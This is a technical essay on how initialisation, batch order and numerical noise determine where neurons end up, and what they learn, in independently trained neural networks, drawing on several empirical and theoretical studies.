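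Summers and Dinneen found something similar with measures that do not depend on neuron order. They trained 14-layer image networks on CIFAR-10, with 100 networks for each of seven settings. Pairs of networks disagreed on 10.7% of test images when only the starting weights differed and on 10.6% when only the batch order did. Centered kernel alignment, which compares whole layers, also varied little with the source of randomness. In a small language model, disagreement was 17.3% with new starting weights and also with a new seed for dropout and similar random operations.

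*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* suggests that initialisation modestly affects behaviour. In its 32-layer networks, trained on an ordinary processor, disagreement was 7.87% with new starting weights and 5.74% with a new batch order. That difference is small compared with the drop in first-layer correlation from 0.74 to 0.13. New starting weights mainly change the index at which each neuron's function ends up, and have much less effect on the network's overall behaviour.

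*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also separated the two factors, in larger models. It compared language models that differed only in starting weights or only in data order, and tracked which kinds of text contributed most and least to training. The patterns were highly consistent across starting weights, and data order seemed to matter somewhat more. These patterns describe the influence of the training text, so they don't show whether the models' neurons kept their positions.

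### Why the third layer agrees least

With a new batch order, the correlation falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.28 in the third, partly because differences build up from layer to layer. A third-layer neuron receives second-layer activations that already differ between the two networks, so its own activations would differ even if its weights were the same.

Its weights have drifted apart too, and the distances allow a rough estimate of how far. If two layers have the same mean and spread of weights, the correlation between the weights of same-index neurons is

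1 − (d/d₀)²,

where d is their distance and d₀ the random-permutation baseline. For a new batch order this gives about 0.92 in the first layer, 0.71 in the second and 0.54 in the third. The third layer's weights thus keep more of their resemblance than its activations do, which is what one would expect if some of the disagreement comes from below.

Cretu and colleagues suggest that large layers are less stable when the randomness changes. That is plausible, but results from this network can't isolate the effect of size. Its third layer is the widest, but it is also the deepest hidden layer and the only fully connected one, so any of these properties could make it less stable.

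### CIFAR-100 and Purchase100

Cretu and colleagues repeated the weight comparison on two other datasets. CIFAR-100 has small colour pictures in 100 classes, and they used the same network with 100 outputs. Purchase100 has records with 600 attributes each, also in 100 classes. For this they used a network with only fully connected layers, whose hidden layers have 512, 256 and 128 neurons. Dividing each distance by its baseline makes the three experiments comparable:

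| Dataset and change | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, starting weights | 102% | 98% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, batch order | 29% | 54% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10, disjoint data | 43% | 68% | 76% |
| CIFAR-100, starting weights | 102% | 103% | 103% |
| CIFAR-100, batch order | 30% | 58% | 79% |
| CIFAR-100, disjoint data | 34% | 66% | 85% |
| Purchase100, starting weights | 98% | 99% | 99% |
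| Purchase100, batch order | 83% | 88% | 78% |
| Purchase100, disjoint data | 87% | 89% | 77% |

The CIFAR-100 results closely follow those for CIFAR-10. In the Purchase100 network, new starting weights again bring every layer to its baseline, but the other changes also come close. A new batch order alone brings the first layer to 83% of the baseline, compared with 29% in the CIFAR-10 network. By the formula above, the weights of same-index neurons would correlate at only about 0.3. A shared start still preserves some agreement in this network, but far less than in the CIFAR-10 network.

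The Purchase100 network also helps separate depth from width, because its layers get narrower towards the output. Its third layer is the deepest and smallest hidden layer, with 32,896 weights and biases, and it agrees best, so depth alone can't explain why agreement falls in the image network. Size fits better but isn't a full explanation. The image network's second layer is nearly as large, at 25,050, yet a new batch order moves it to only 54% of its baseline, against 78% for the third layer of the Purchase100 network. The two networks also differ in their data and layer type, and no experiment in the study varies these separately.

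Cretu and colleagues report activation correlations only for the CIFAR-10 network, so it is unknown whether neurons with the same index in the Purchase100 network still respond to the same records despite their different weights.

### Did the weights simply stay near their start?

The distance between copies that share starting weights is zero before training. If training moved the weights only a little, the copies would end close together whatever they had learned. The small distances might then come from the shared starting weights and be weak evidence about learned features.

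The distances limit how much this explanation can account for. Suppose training moves a layer of the target by u and the same layer of a copy by v. The final distance between them is ‖u − v‖, which cannot exceed ‖u‖ + ‖v‖. In the third layer, the distance of 21.51 for a new batch order means the two layers moved by at least 10.8 on average. The size of the trained layer's weights, measured around their mean, is the baseline divided by √2, or about 22.5. The third layer must therefore have moved by roughly half its final size or more.

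In the first layer, where agreement is strongest, the same calculation gives a minimum distance of only 1.7, compared with a size of 8.4. The weights may have moved much further, since two copies can travel a long way in the same direction. The first-layer baseline also rises with a larger training set, which suggests that training changes these weights substantially but doesn't give their actual distance from the start.

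Same-index filters in the two convolutional layers have activation correlations of 0.74 and 0.67, so they clearly respond in similar ways. This rules out the concern that numerically close weights might still produce neurons with different behaviour. But the correlations, like the weights, reflect the shared start. Before training, the copies are identical and each neuron correlates perfectly with its counterpart, so filters that hardly moved would have correlations even higher than 0.74.

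Cretu and colleagues' tables do not compare each trained neuron with its own untrained version, which would be needed to separate what the runs learned from what they kept of their initial weights. If a filter correlated at 0.74 with its counterpart in the other run and at only 0.2 with its untrained version, both runs would have learned much the same thing at that index. If it correlated at 0.9 with its untrained version, most of the agreement between runs could come from random weights that training left unchanged.

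Their conclusion about position holds in both cases, because the starting weights would determine where each neuron ends up. It remains uncertain how much of the agreement reflects features the networks learned.

### No run with nothing changed

Cretu and colleagues' tables also lack a control in which a copy repeats the target's training with the same images and all the same seeds. On a GPU, such a copy could still differ from the target, as *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) found. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, networks trained on a GPU from the same start disagreed on 3.7% of test images when the batch order was also the same, and on 5.85% when it differed. Nearly two thirds of the disagreement seen with different batch orders was therefore present even when the order was unchanged.

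If neuron positions behave the same way, part of the 3.42 for a new batch order is hardware noise. The main result still holds, because noise that affects every copy can't explain why only new starting weights bring the distance up to the baseline. But the noise makes it harder to interpret the nearly equal scores for batch order and dropout masks in every layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Each might have its own effect of that size, or both might set off an instability that any small disturbance would.

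The Purchase100 table may contain an accidental control. It has a row for new dropout masks, but the paper mentions only ReLU after that network's hidden layers, while it specifies 5% dropout for a similar network for another dataset. If the Purchase100 network had no dropout, a new dropout seed changed nothing, and the hardware alone produced the first-layer distance of 45.02 in that row. That is 79% of the baseline, almost as much as for a new batch order. The network may still have had dropout, since the paper carries over its remaining training settings from the image network.

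Another weakness is that Cretu and colleagues report the number of copies only for the data changes, with three for disjoint sets and five for overlapping ones. This omission hardly matters for the large effects. The first-layer scores for batch order and starting weights differ by 8.67, while the reported spread for each is 0.34. The omission matters more for small effects, such as the first-layer difference of 0.10 between batch order and dropout masks, which is well within the spread.

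All the copies in the main table also share one target, so the spread does not include variation between targets. *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of how seeds affect the measured quality of image generators, found that the same starting weights could rank among the best three of ten with one combination of data order and training noise, and among the worst three with another. Changing one factor at a time therefore understated the total variation between seeds. This is less of a concern for Cretu and colleagues' results, because new starting weights gave the same result alone and together with the other changes. In a separate test with ten targets, a classifier that took hidden activations as input also transferred far better between networks with the same starting weights.

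The networks in these comparisons have at most about 700,000 weights, and none has the residual connections or normalisation layers common in larger models. The Purchase100 results show that the benefit of starting from the same initial weights can vary widely even among networks this small, so the CIFAR-10 figures are a poor guide to how many neurons would keep their positions in a large language model.

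## How the starting weights decide which neuron learns what

When Cretu and colleagues changed one random choice at a time, only new starting weights brought same-position agreement down to chance level. The reason lies in the way gradient descent updates a layer. In a network with one output, the gradient for the weight from input r to hidden neuron i is

e · vᵢ · σ′(zᵢ) · xᵣ,

where e is how fast the loss changes with the output, vᵢ is the neuron's outgoing weight, zᵢ is its total before the nonlinear function, σ′ is the slope of that function and xᵣ is the input. The neuron's index affects the result only through zᵢ and vᵢ, which depend on its own weights. Two neurons with the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight therefore get the same update, and they are still identical after it. This holds for every batch, so no order or choice of training examples can separate them, although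 dropout can, by zeroing one and not the other. Without dropout, a layer of 500 identical neurons would be no more use than a single neuron.

The formula also explains why the job learned at each position depends on the starting weights. If we swap the starting weights of neurons 3 and 8 and train on the same batches as before, their updates swap too, and we get the same network with those two neurons swapped (leaving aside dropout and rounding errors). The training procedure never refers to a neuron's index, so its position can matter only through the weights that started there. This does not yet explain how random weights that have nothing to do with the task can lead a neuron to learn one job rather than another.

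### Two student neurons and two teacher neurons

In their classic 1995 analysis, *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla studied a "student" network that trains on the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network. This setup is useful because what the student's neurons have to learn is known in advance. A student neuron has specialised when its weights match those of one teacher neuron.

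Take two hidden neurons in each network. The student's output is g(J₁·x) + g(J₂·x), where J₁ and J₂ are the neurons' incoming weights and g is an S-shaped function from −1 to 1. The outgoing weights stay at 1 throughout. The teacher has the same form with weights B₁ and B₂, which have length 1 and are at right angles. Each training step uses a new random input. The quantity to watch is the overlap

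Rᵢₙ = Jᵢ · Bₙ,

which measures how far student neuron i points in the direction of teacher neuron n. The student is perfect if J₁ = B₁ and J₂ = B₂, but also if J₁ = B₂ and J₂ = B₁.

Suppose that both student neurons start with tiny weights in the plane of B₁ and B₂, and that neuron 1 is slightly closer to B₁ and neuron 2 to B₂. The equations of motion in Saad and Solla's *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks* then give approximately these overlaps for a small learning rate:

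| Training time | J₁ with B₁ | J₁ with B₂ | J₂ with B₁ | J₂ with B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Time here is the learning rate times the number of examples, divided by the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs and a learning rate of 0.1, one unit of time is 10,000 examples.

At first both neurons move towards the average of the two teacher neurons, because this is the quickest way to reduce the error. They soon come close to a symmetric state in which all four overlaps equal 1/√6, or 0.408. The error there is 0.0116, compared with 0.333 for a student whose weights are all zero. The error cannot fall further while both neurons do the same thing, so progress stalls on what Saad and Solla call a plateau.

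The symmetric state is unstable, though. If J₁ has a little more of B₁ and a little less of B₂, and J₂ has the reverse, the imbalance grows in proportion to its size. The formula that Saad and Solla derived gives a time constant of

(π/4) · √3 · 5^(3/2) ≈ 15.2

for two neurons, so the imbalance doubles about every 10.5 units of time. During the first part of this growth the error hardly changes, because the imbalance has no first-order effect on it. The loss curve looks flat while the neurons are already separating. Eventually each neuron matches one teacher neuron and the error falls to zero.

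If we swap the starting overlaps, so that J₁ has 0.01 with B₁ and 0.02 with B₂, and J₂ has the reverse, the values in every row of the table swap too, and neuron 1 ends up as a copy of B₂. The two trained students give the same output for every input, but their neurons are in the opposite order.

The comparison between the neurons decides the outcome, rather than each neuron's own preference. If both start closer to B₁, the shared part of that preference dies out on the way to the plateau, and the neuron with the stronger preference gets B₁. With small starting overlaps, neuron 1 becomes a copy of B₁ if

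(R₁₁ − R₁₂) − (R₂₁ − R₂₂)

is positive, and a copy of B₂ if it is negative. The job a neuron ends up with therefore depends on the other neurons' starting weights as well as its own.

The size of the initial difference affects only how long the plateau lasts. Making it a thousand times smaller would delay the split by about 105 units but would not change which neuron learns what. Saad and Solla's own example had three neurons in each network. They drew the starting overlaps from the range 0 to 10⁻¹², and the neurons still specialised. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) also found that the length of the plateau depends on the logarithm of the variance of the starting overlaps.

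The calculation leaves out the random effects of individual examples. It becomes exact only as the number of inputs grows without limit, when those effects average out and only the starting weights can break the tie. In a real network, the examples in the first batches also push the neurons in slightly different directions, which could outweigh a very small initial difference.

### Larger networks and other tasks

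Real networks rarely have exactly one neuron per job. *Soft Mode* describes a student network with four neurons and a teacher with two. Student neurons 1 and 2 came to imitate one teacher neuron, and neurons 3 and 4 came to imitate the other. A second run might divide the jobs three to one, which would leave one neuron without a proper partner, like the sixth face filter in Li and colleagues' example.

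In *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, Inoue, Park and Okada found that ordinary gradient descent takes longer to break the symmetry between hidden units when the teacher's weight vectors are more correlated. With natural gradient descent, which corrects each step for how strongly the weights affect the output, they found no plateau at any level of correlation in the limit of a low learning rate.

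Specialisation can also fail, leaving the teacher's features spread across several student neurons instead of each neuron learning one. In 2019, Goldt and colleagues linked this outcome to the choice of nonlinear function. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) argues that the initialisation is chiefly responsible. If that is right, the starting weights influence both the order of the neurons and whether individual neurons have clear counterparts in another network.

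The clearest example of starting weights deciding what a neuron learns comes from modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2. Networks that learn this task represent the numbers as waves, and each neuron ends up with one dominant frequency. Before training, a neuron's random weights contain a mixture of all frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows that the frequencies within a neuron grow without affecting one another, and proves that the initial conditions determine which one becomes dominant. It calls this a lottery ticket drawn at initialisation. In principle, one could predict each neuron's frequency from the starting weights alone.

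That result depends on the task's unusually clean structure. For image networks, researchers have no list of the functions a neuron could learn to compare with the starting weights, so they have looked for indirect signs.

### Looking for the order before training

In *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of fully connected networks on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The networks in each pair had different starting weights and independently shuffled data. After five epochs, they matched the two networks' neurons by their activations. They then applied the re-ordering from that match to one network's untrained weights and averaged the result with the other network's untrained weights.

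Each untrained network classifies pictures at chance level, but averaging two re-ordered initialisations gave accuracy well above chance, and averaging more raised it further. This suggests that neurons which end up with the same role already have something in common at the start, and that averaging keeps what they share and cancels part of the rest.

The above-chance accuracy of these averages shows that random weights contain usable material for the task, but it does not prove that they already determine which neuron will learn what. The order of 2,048 neurons, the width of each hidden layer in one of these experiments, can hold nearly 20,000 bits of information. A re-ordering chosen with the help of the training data could put some of that information into the average even if it had little to do with the neurons' later jobs. Benzing and colleagues found such re-orderings without training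 the networks at all. They computed the direction in which an optimiser would move one untrained network, then ordered the other network's neurons so that the path from the first network to the second ran as closely as possible in that direction. The resulting averages performed about as well as those from the trained match.

Neither method worked for convolutional networks, where the averaged initialisations did little or no better than chance. The finding may therefore not apply to Cretu and colleagues' image network, which is partly convolutional.

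Sharma and colleagues asked how far back in training a re-ordering found after training remains valid. They trained pairs of VGG-16 networks, a 16-layer convolutional design, on CIFAR-10 with different starting weights and batch orders. Without re-ordering, the blend of two trained networks had an error rate about 70 percentage points higher than the networks themselves. Re-ordering one of them reduced this barrier to between 3 and 8 points. The barrier stayed in that range when they applied the same re-ordering to weights saved throughout training.

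This result means little at the very start of training, because an untrained network already gets about 90% of the images wrong and blending can hardly make it worse. Once the networks have learned something, the result suggests that neurons matched at the end of training have been compatible since that point, with no large-scale swapping of functions between them.

To find out when the order settles, Sharma and colleagues computed a re-ordering from the weights at each stage of training and tested it on the finished networks. The barrier between the finished networks fell rapidly as the re-ordering was taken from later in the first epochs, and from about epoch 10 of 150 it was similar to the barrier with the final re-ordering. The lower layers settled first. The share of neurons that the early and final re-orderings sent to the same place was higher in those layers and rose as training went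 on.

Another test copied two partly trained networks and continued training the copies with different batch orders. For copies made from about epoch 5 onward, the re-ordering computed for the original pair also aligned them. By then, changing the order of the remaining batches apparently no longer changed which neuron learned what.

Re-orderings computed from the untrained weights, by contrast, did not reduce the barrier between the trained networks. Sharma and colleagues note that this differs from what Benzing and colleagues saw in smaller networks. In VGG-16, the first few epochs of batches might settle the order, or the starting weights might largely decide it in a way that weight matching can't detect. Some evidence supports the second explanation. A re-ordering computed early in training brought the two networks' weights at that point closer together than the final re-ordering did,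 but it reduced the barrier less, so the neurons with the most similar weights then were often the wrong ones to match.

### Re-ordering a network before training it

If the start decides the order, one could try to choose the order in advance. Cretu and colleagues did this from the position of an attacker, who has the trained target but not its starting weights. They gave a new network random weights, re-ordered its neurons to resemble the trained target as closely as possible, and only then trained it. For the re-ordering they used the top-down method, which starts at the output layer. These are the weight distances from the target after training, when the new network also differed in its batch order, dropout masks and training images:

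| Re-ordering | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | 16.56 | 30.98 | 12.87 |
| Before training | 12.49 | 16.00 | 30.39 | 8.56 |
| After training | 10.80 | 14.98 | 30.37 | 5.71 |

Re-ordering neurons before training did not reduce the distance between the networks in the first layer, and reduced it only slightly in the next two. Cretu and colleagues attribute this to noise from comparing an untrained network with a trained one. However, the third layer is weak evidence that re-ordering before training fails, because top-down re-ordering after training reduced the distance there no further.

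In the output layer, by contrast, re-ordering before training delivered 60% of the improvement that the same method achieved after training. This is probably because each of the 500 neurons in the third layer has ten outgoing weights with known meanings, one for each class. If a neuron starts with a positive weight to "ship" and a negative one to "frog", the method can place it where the target has a neuron with similar connections. With 500 candidates and only ten numbers to match, it will often find a reasonable fit. A filter in the second layer has 12,500 outgoing weights, and there are only 50 candidates. Random vectors that long are all about equally far from any target, so no candidate fits much better than the others.

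With PyTorch's default settings, the output layer's starting weights would have a total size of about 1.8, compared with about 9 after training, so what remains of them probably accounts for only a small part of that layer's gain, the drop from 12.87 to 8.56. The rest must come from growth during training, which suggests that neurons tended to strengthen their connections to the classes they favoured by chance at the start. The failure in the lower layers therefore looks as much like a limit of the matching method as evidence against an early assignment.

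### What training erases

Training can erase the effect of some properties of a network's starting weights. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) multiplied the random starting weights of image networks by different factors and measured how much the final accuracy depended on the factor. They trained a nine-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, test accuracy differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best and worst factors, although every network fitted its training images almost perfectly. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left the difference essentially unchanged.

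With the Adam optimiser, the difference was only 4.3 points. It disappeared with well-tuned gradient descent, which used a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) and data augmentation. Das and colleagues conclude that forgetting depends on the whole training procedure rather than on its length or how well the network fits the data.

Training a network well doesn't necessarily erase the neuron order set by its starting weights. Cretu and colleagues also used Adam, and the starting weights still determined the positions in their networks. Order should be harder to erase than scale. Weight decay favours some overall sizes of weights over others, so runs that start at different scales can drift towards the same one. But every order of the neurons has the same loss and the same weight penalty, so neither moves two runs towards a common order. The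 positions would agree across runs only if the architecture itself treated them differently.

### Giving every position an identity

*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* tests such architectures. In the more successful version, which Lim, Putterman and colleagues call W-asymmetric, every neuron has some incoming weights that training can't change. These fixed weights are in a different pattern of positions for each neuron. Their values are random but large, and in one example their typical size is 1, while the trainable weights are around 0.03. Swapping two neurons would require swapping their fixed weights too, which training can't do. Lim and colleagues prove that distinct patterns are enough to remove the permutation symmetry of a fully connected network when the fixed weights are set to zero.

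They then trained pairs of networks from different starting weights. Both members of a pair had the same fixed weights in the same places. The table gives the loss barrier at the midpoint between the two networks, averaged over at least five pairs:

| Network | Standard | Standard, re-ordered after training | W-asymmetric, not re-ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network, CIFAR-10 | 3.287 | 2.041 | 0.934 |
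| The same, eight times wider | 2.640 | 0.509 | 0.031 |
| Graph network, research papers | 1.475 | 0.269 | 0.095 |

For the wide residual network, the barrier almost disappeared without any re-ordering, and was lower than the barrier between standard networks after matching with the method of Ainsworth and colleagues. Independently trained networks can therefore line up well enough to average if their neurons' positions are no longer interchangeable. In the narrower network, a substantial barrier remained and varied widely between pairs (standard deviation 0.72), so permutation symmetry may not be the only obstacle.

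Removing the symmetry mathematically was not enough. Lim and colleagues found that the fixed weights had to be much larger than ordinary starting weights, and that fixing only the neurons' biases did not work well. Their other design left the weights alone and replaced the nonlinear function with one that mixes neurons through a fixed random matrix. This design also provably has no permutation symmetry, but it reduced the barrier in the wide residual network only to 1.492. Small differences between positions evidently do not stop two runs from assigning the jobs differently. This is consistent with the two-neuron example, where the neurons' random starting weights determined the outcome. A mild preference built into the architecture would have to compete with those weights.

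Besides labelling the positions, the fixed weights give both networks a large set of identical connections, much like a shared part of the initialisation that training never changes. Some of the reduction in the barrier may come from these shared connections rather than from the loss of symmetry, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

The weights of two trained asymmetric networks were often about as far apart as those of two standard ones, which can happen even when the barrier between them is low. Lim and colleagues did not compare the activations of individual neurons, so their results do not show whether neuron 17 in one asymmetric network responds to the same images as neuron 17 in the other.

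## Batch order, rounding errors and the sensitivity of early training

Two networks with identical starting weights still end up different if they see the training examples in different orders. When Cretu and colleagues changed only the batch order, the correlation between neurons in the same position was 0.74 in the first layer and 0.28 in the third, both far above chance.

### How a different order changes the weights

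A model with a single weight w is enough to produce a difference. Its output for an input x is wx, and its loss on an example with target y is ½(wx − y)², so the gradient is (wx − y)x. Suppose example A has input 1 and target 1, and example B has input 2 and target 1. The weight starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and each batch holds one example:

| Order | w after the first step | w after the second step |
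|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| B, then A | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Both runs use each example once, but they compute the gradients at different values of w. The gradient for B is −2 at w = 0 and only −1.6 at w = 0.1. If g is an example's gradient at the starting point, h is its curvature (how fast the gradient changes with w) and η is the learning rate, the two results differ by

η²(h_B g_A − h_A g_B).

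In this example, the gap is 0.01 × (4 × (−1) − 1 × (−2)) = −0.02. The learning rate is squared, so dividing it by ten makes the gap from one such swap a hundred times smaller, although the run then needs about ten times as many steps to cover the same distance.

In this model the gap closes, because the combined loss has a single minimum at w = 0.6 and both orders reach it if the learning rate falls gradually. A neural network has many minima, so two runs can end at different ones. Once their weights differ, their gradients differ even on the same batch. ReLU can magnify a small difference, because a neuron whose total input for some example is just above zero in one network and just below it in the other gets an update from that example only in the first.

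The order of examples within a batch matters only through rounding, because the update adds up their gradients. Snapp and Shamir (2021) measured this effect in *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks*. They trained pairs of models on artificial data with 32 yes-or-no features, and each model saw about 67 million examples once, in batches of 32. In one setting, both models in a pair had the same starting weights and the same batches, and only the order of calculation within a batch could vary.

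A linear model, whose loss has a single minimum, gave almost identical predictions in both runs. Predictions differed only slightly more in models with one or two hidden neurons, but the differences were significant in deep networks with a nonlinear activation function. They were larger with ReLU than with smooth functions. When Snapp and Shamir shuffled the examples across about a million batches, even the linear model's predictions differed considerably between runs, because training stopped before the two runs reached their common minimum.

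### Splitting one network in two

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tested when batch order matters by training one network up to step t and making two copies. They finished training the copies with different batch orders and augmentations, then measured the loss barrier between the resulting networks. Copies made near the start of training ended with a barrier between them, but copies made after the first few epochs did not, so by then the remaining randomness no longer determined which low-loss region a network reached.

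Their copies received different batches at every step after the split. A barrier could therefore come from thousands of small differences adding up, or from a single difference in the first few steps. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, separated these possibilities by disturbing one copy once and keeping everything else the same:

1. Train a network up to step t and copy it.
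2. Add a small perturbation to the weights of one copy.
3. Train both copies to the end with the same batches, the same augmentations and deterministic arithmetic.
4. Measure the barrier between them.

Without a perturbation, the two copies came out exactly identical, so any difference must come from step 2.

The main experiments trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps of 128 images each, or 64 passes over the data. The networks reached about 89% accuracy on test images. The learning rate rose during the first 2% of training and then fell steadily. Kwok and colleagues perturbed the networks with either the gradient of an extra batch, which imitates a single training step on different data, or random noise spread over all the weights. They scaled both perturbations relative to the size of the starting weights.

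### One altered weight

A perturbation of 0.01% before the first training step was enough to create a large barrier. Kwok and colleagues then perturbed fewer and fewer of the network's roughly one million weights. Changing a single weight by about a ten-thousandth of its typical starting size still produced a barrier. That change is well below the noise from ordinary hardware, so rounding alone could separate two otherwise identical runs on a GPU without deterministic routines.

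The sensitive period is short. The same perturbations caused much lower barriers when applied at step 125, 0.5% of the way through training. By then the network had seen 16,000 images, about a third of the training set. The learning rate was still rising, so smaller updates can't explain the drop in barriers. Halfway through training, only perturbations of 10% produced any barrier.

Near the start of training, random noise and an extra batch gradient both led to high barriers. Later, the networks tolerated noise better than a gradient of the same size. Kwok and colleagues conclude that early sensitivity comes mainly from the state of the network rather than the direction of the perturbation.

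A tiny gap between two networks might grow because, in a standard approximation, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the gap by 1 − ηh along a direction with curvature h. With η = 0.1 and h = 4, the factor is 0.6 and the gap shrinks. With h = −2, where the loss curves downwards, the factor is 1.2, and after 50 such steps the gap is about 9,100 times larger. The plateau in Saad and Solla's two-neuron example has a direction in which the loss curves downwards.

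This approximation predicts exponential growth, but Kwok and colleagues found that neither the weight distance nor the barrier grew exponentially over training. The curves for perturbations of very different sizes were also almost indistinguishable. The cause of the observed rate of separation is still unknown.

A longer warm-up (the phase in which the learning rate rises) and a wider and shallower network each reduced the sensitivity, and combining them reduced it further. Even so, a barrier remained for perturbations at initialisation. The Adam optimiser made training less stable. The paper is inconsistent about batch size and weight decay. The main text describes larger batches as stabilising and weight decay as destabilising, while an appendix describes the opposite for both.

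Kwok and colleagues used the weight matching algorithm of Ainsworth and colleagues to re-order the neurons in each pair of finished networks, but this did not lower the barriers. They think it unlikely that the algorithm missed a better order, because it does lower barriers between networks with different starting weights. They also compared the outputs of the last residual block using a version of centered kernel alignment, a similarity score that ignores neuron order. Earlier and larger perturbations made these outputs less alike, and pairs with less similar outputs tended to have higher barriers. The networks therefore differed in what they computed, not just in the order of their neurons.

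### Starting from a trained network

Networks that start from trained weights are much less sensitive. Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 for 20,000 steps. They perturbed one copy at the first step of fine-tuning:

| Size of perturbation | Final weight distance | Loss barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 39.41 | 0.00 |
| 0.1% | 39.46 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 40.41 | 0.00 |

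A thousandfold increase in the perturbation hardly changed the final distance between the networks, and there was no loss barrier between any of the pairs. Two networks can therefore drift well apart in their weights and still be averaged successfully, which is a reason not to treat weight distance as a measure of how differently they work.

More pre-training does not always make later training more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on five language tasks, starting from each of three stages of its pre-training. On two of the tasks, starting from the last stage led to the highest barriers.

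Weight matching left every neuron where it was when applied to the fine-tuned BERT models and to image transformers. This would be expected if each neuron still resembled its counterpart at the same index more than any other. But it is weak evidence of how far fine-tuning changed the neurons, because both copies inherit large trained weights.

### Disagreement between predictions

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* describes a similar experiment that measured predictions instead of barriers. It multiplied one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 at the start of training and left all the seeds unchanged. After 128 epochs on CIFAR-10, the altered network and the original disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. Changing only the first batch, or the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect.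 Summers and Dinneen had earlier found that changing one bit of the starting weights was enough to cause such differences.

In short training runs, a shared start still made a difference. The altered network disagreed with the original on 7.0% to 7.5% of images, compared with about 8.5% for networks with different seeds. The variation in test accuracy follows the same pattern. With four epochs of training, changing only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.38 percentage points, and changing the starting weights, batch order and augmentation together gave 0.45. With 64 epochs, the figures were 0.158 and 0.160. In long runs, any one source of randomness produces nearly all the variation, so it makes no sense to assign each source a share of the total.

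*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, a study of such disagreement, or "churn", seems to suggest the opposite. In its CPU runs, sharing the batch order and augmentations alone lowered disagreement from 7.96% to 7.87%, less than the variation between runs. Sharing the starting weights alone lowered it to 5.74%, and sharing all three eliminated it.

A shared batch order removes 5.74 points of disagreement when the starting weights are also the same, and 0.09 points when they are different. The gradient from a batch depends on the network's current weights. Neuron 17 has different weights in two unrelated networks, so the same images update it differently in each. Sharing the order can therefore only preserve a correspondence that already exists between the networks.

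It is harder to explain why a shared start reduced disagreement by more than a quarter in the churn study but by almost nothing after 128 epochs in the other experiment. Training length may explain the difference, since the benefit also faded with longer training within that experiment. The learning rate may also matter. According to *On the Variance*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) found that batch order mattered less than initialisation when the learning rate was below its best value, while Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) found that batch order mattered more. These results don't support a general ranking of batch order and initialisation.

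### In the same place but not the same

Cretu and colleagues found neurons roughly in place after a change of batch order. This is consistent with the finding that altering one weight can change predictions almost as much as a completely new set of seeds. Disagreement and barriers depend on what the whole network computes, which can change while every neuron stays closer to its old counterpart than to any other.

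A rough calculation shows how a barrier can arise without any neuron changing position. If two weight vectors have the same length and a correlation of c, their average correlates with each of them at √((1 + c)/2). With the earlier estimates for a new batch order (0.92, 0.71 and 0.54 in the three hidden layers), the averaged neurons would correlate with the originals at about 0.98, 0.92 and 0.88, compared with 0.71 for unrelated neurons. Each averaged neuron differs slightly from both originals and receives slightly wrong inputs from the layer below. Over 20 layers, these errors could build up into a barrier. Re-ordering the neurons would not help, because each neuron's best available partner is already at the same index.

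This explanation fits the results, but Kwok and colleagues did not measure same-position correlations, so it is not certain that the neurons in their perturbed networks stayed in place. In the ResNet-20 experiments, weight matching did move some neurons, and it tended to move more of them when the barrier was higher. Those neurons may have changed places, or they may no longer have had counterparts, in which case the algorithm would have matched them more or less arbitrarily.

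A shared starting point therefore gives a good first guess about where to find a neuron's counterpart. Anyone reusing an interpretation still needs to check that the counterpart responds to the same inputs, especially in the upper layers.

### A lower learning rate

The learning rate strongly affects how much of the correspondence survives. Cretu and colleagues retrained their small image network at two rates, and at the lower rate they also tried a longer patience, the number of epochs without improvement before the rate is halved. The table gives the weight distances from the target network:

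| Initial learning rate and patience | What differs | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 5 epochs | Neuron order only | 16.74 | 24.50 | 48.78 |
| | Starting weights | 17.23 | 24.23 | 47.19 |
| | Batch order | 8.01 | 16.66 | 41.41 |
| 0.001, 5 epochs | Neuron order only | 9.37 | 11.19 | 21.25 |
| | Starting weights | 9.86 | 11.38 | 21.31 |
| | Batch order | 1.02 | 2.62 | 5.97 |
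| 0.001, 10 epochs | Neuron order only | 10.27 | 12.13 | 22.04 |
| | Starting weights | 10.96 | 12.50 | 22.25 |
| | Batch order | 1.24 | 3.16 | 7.75 |

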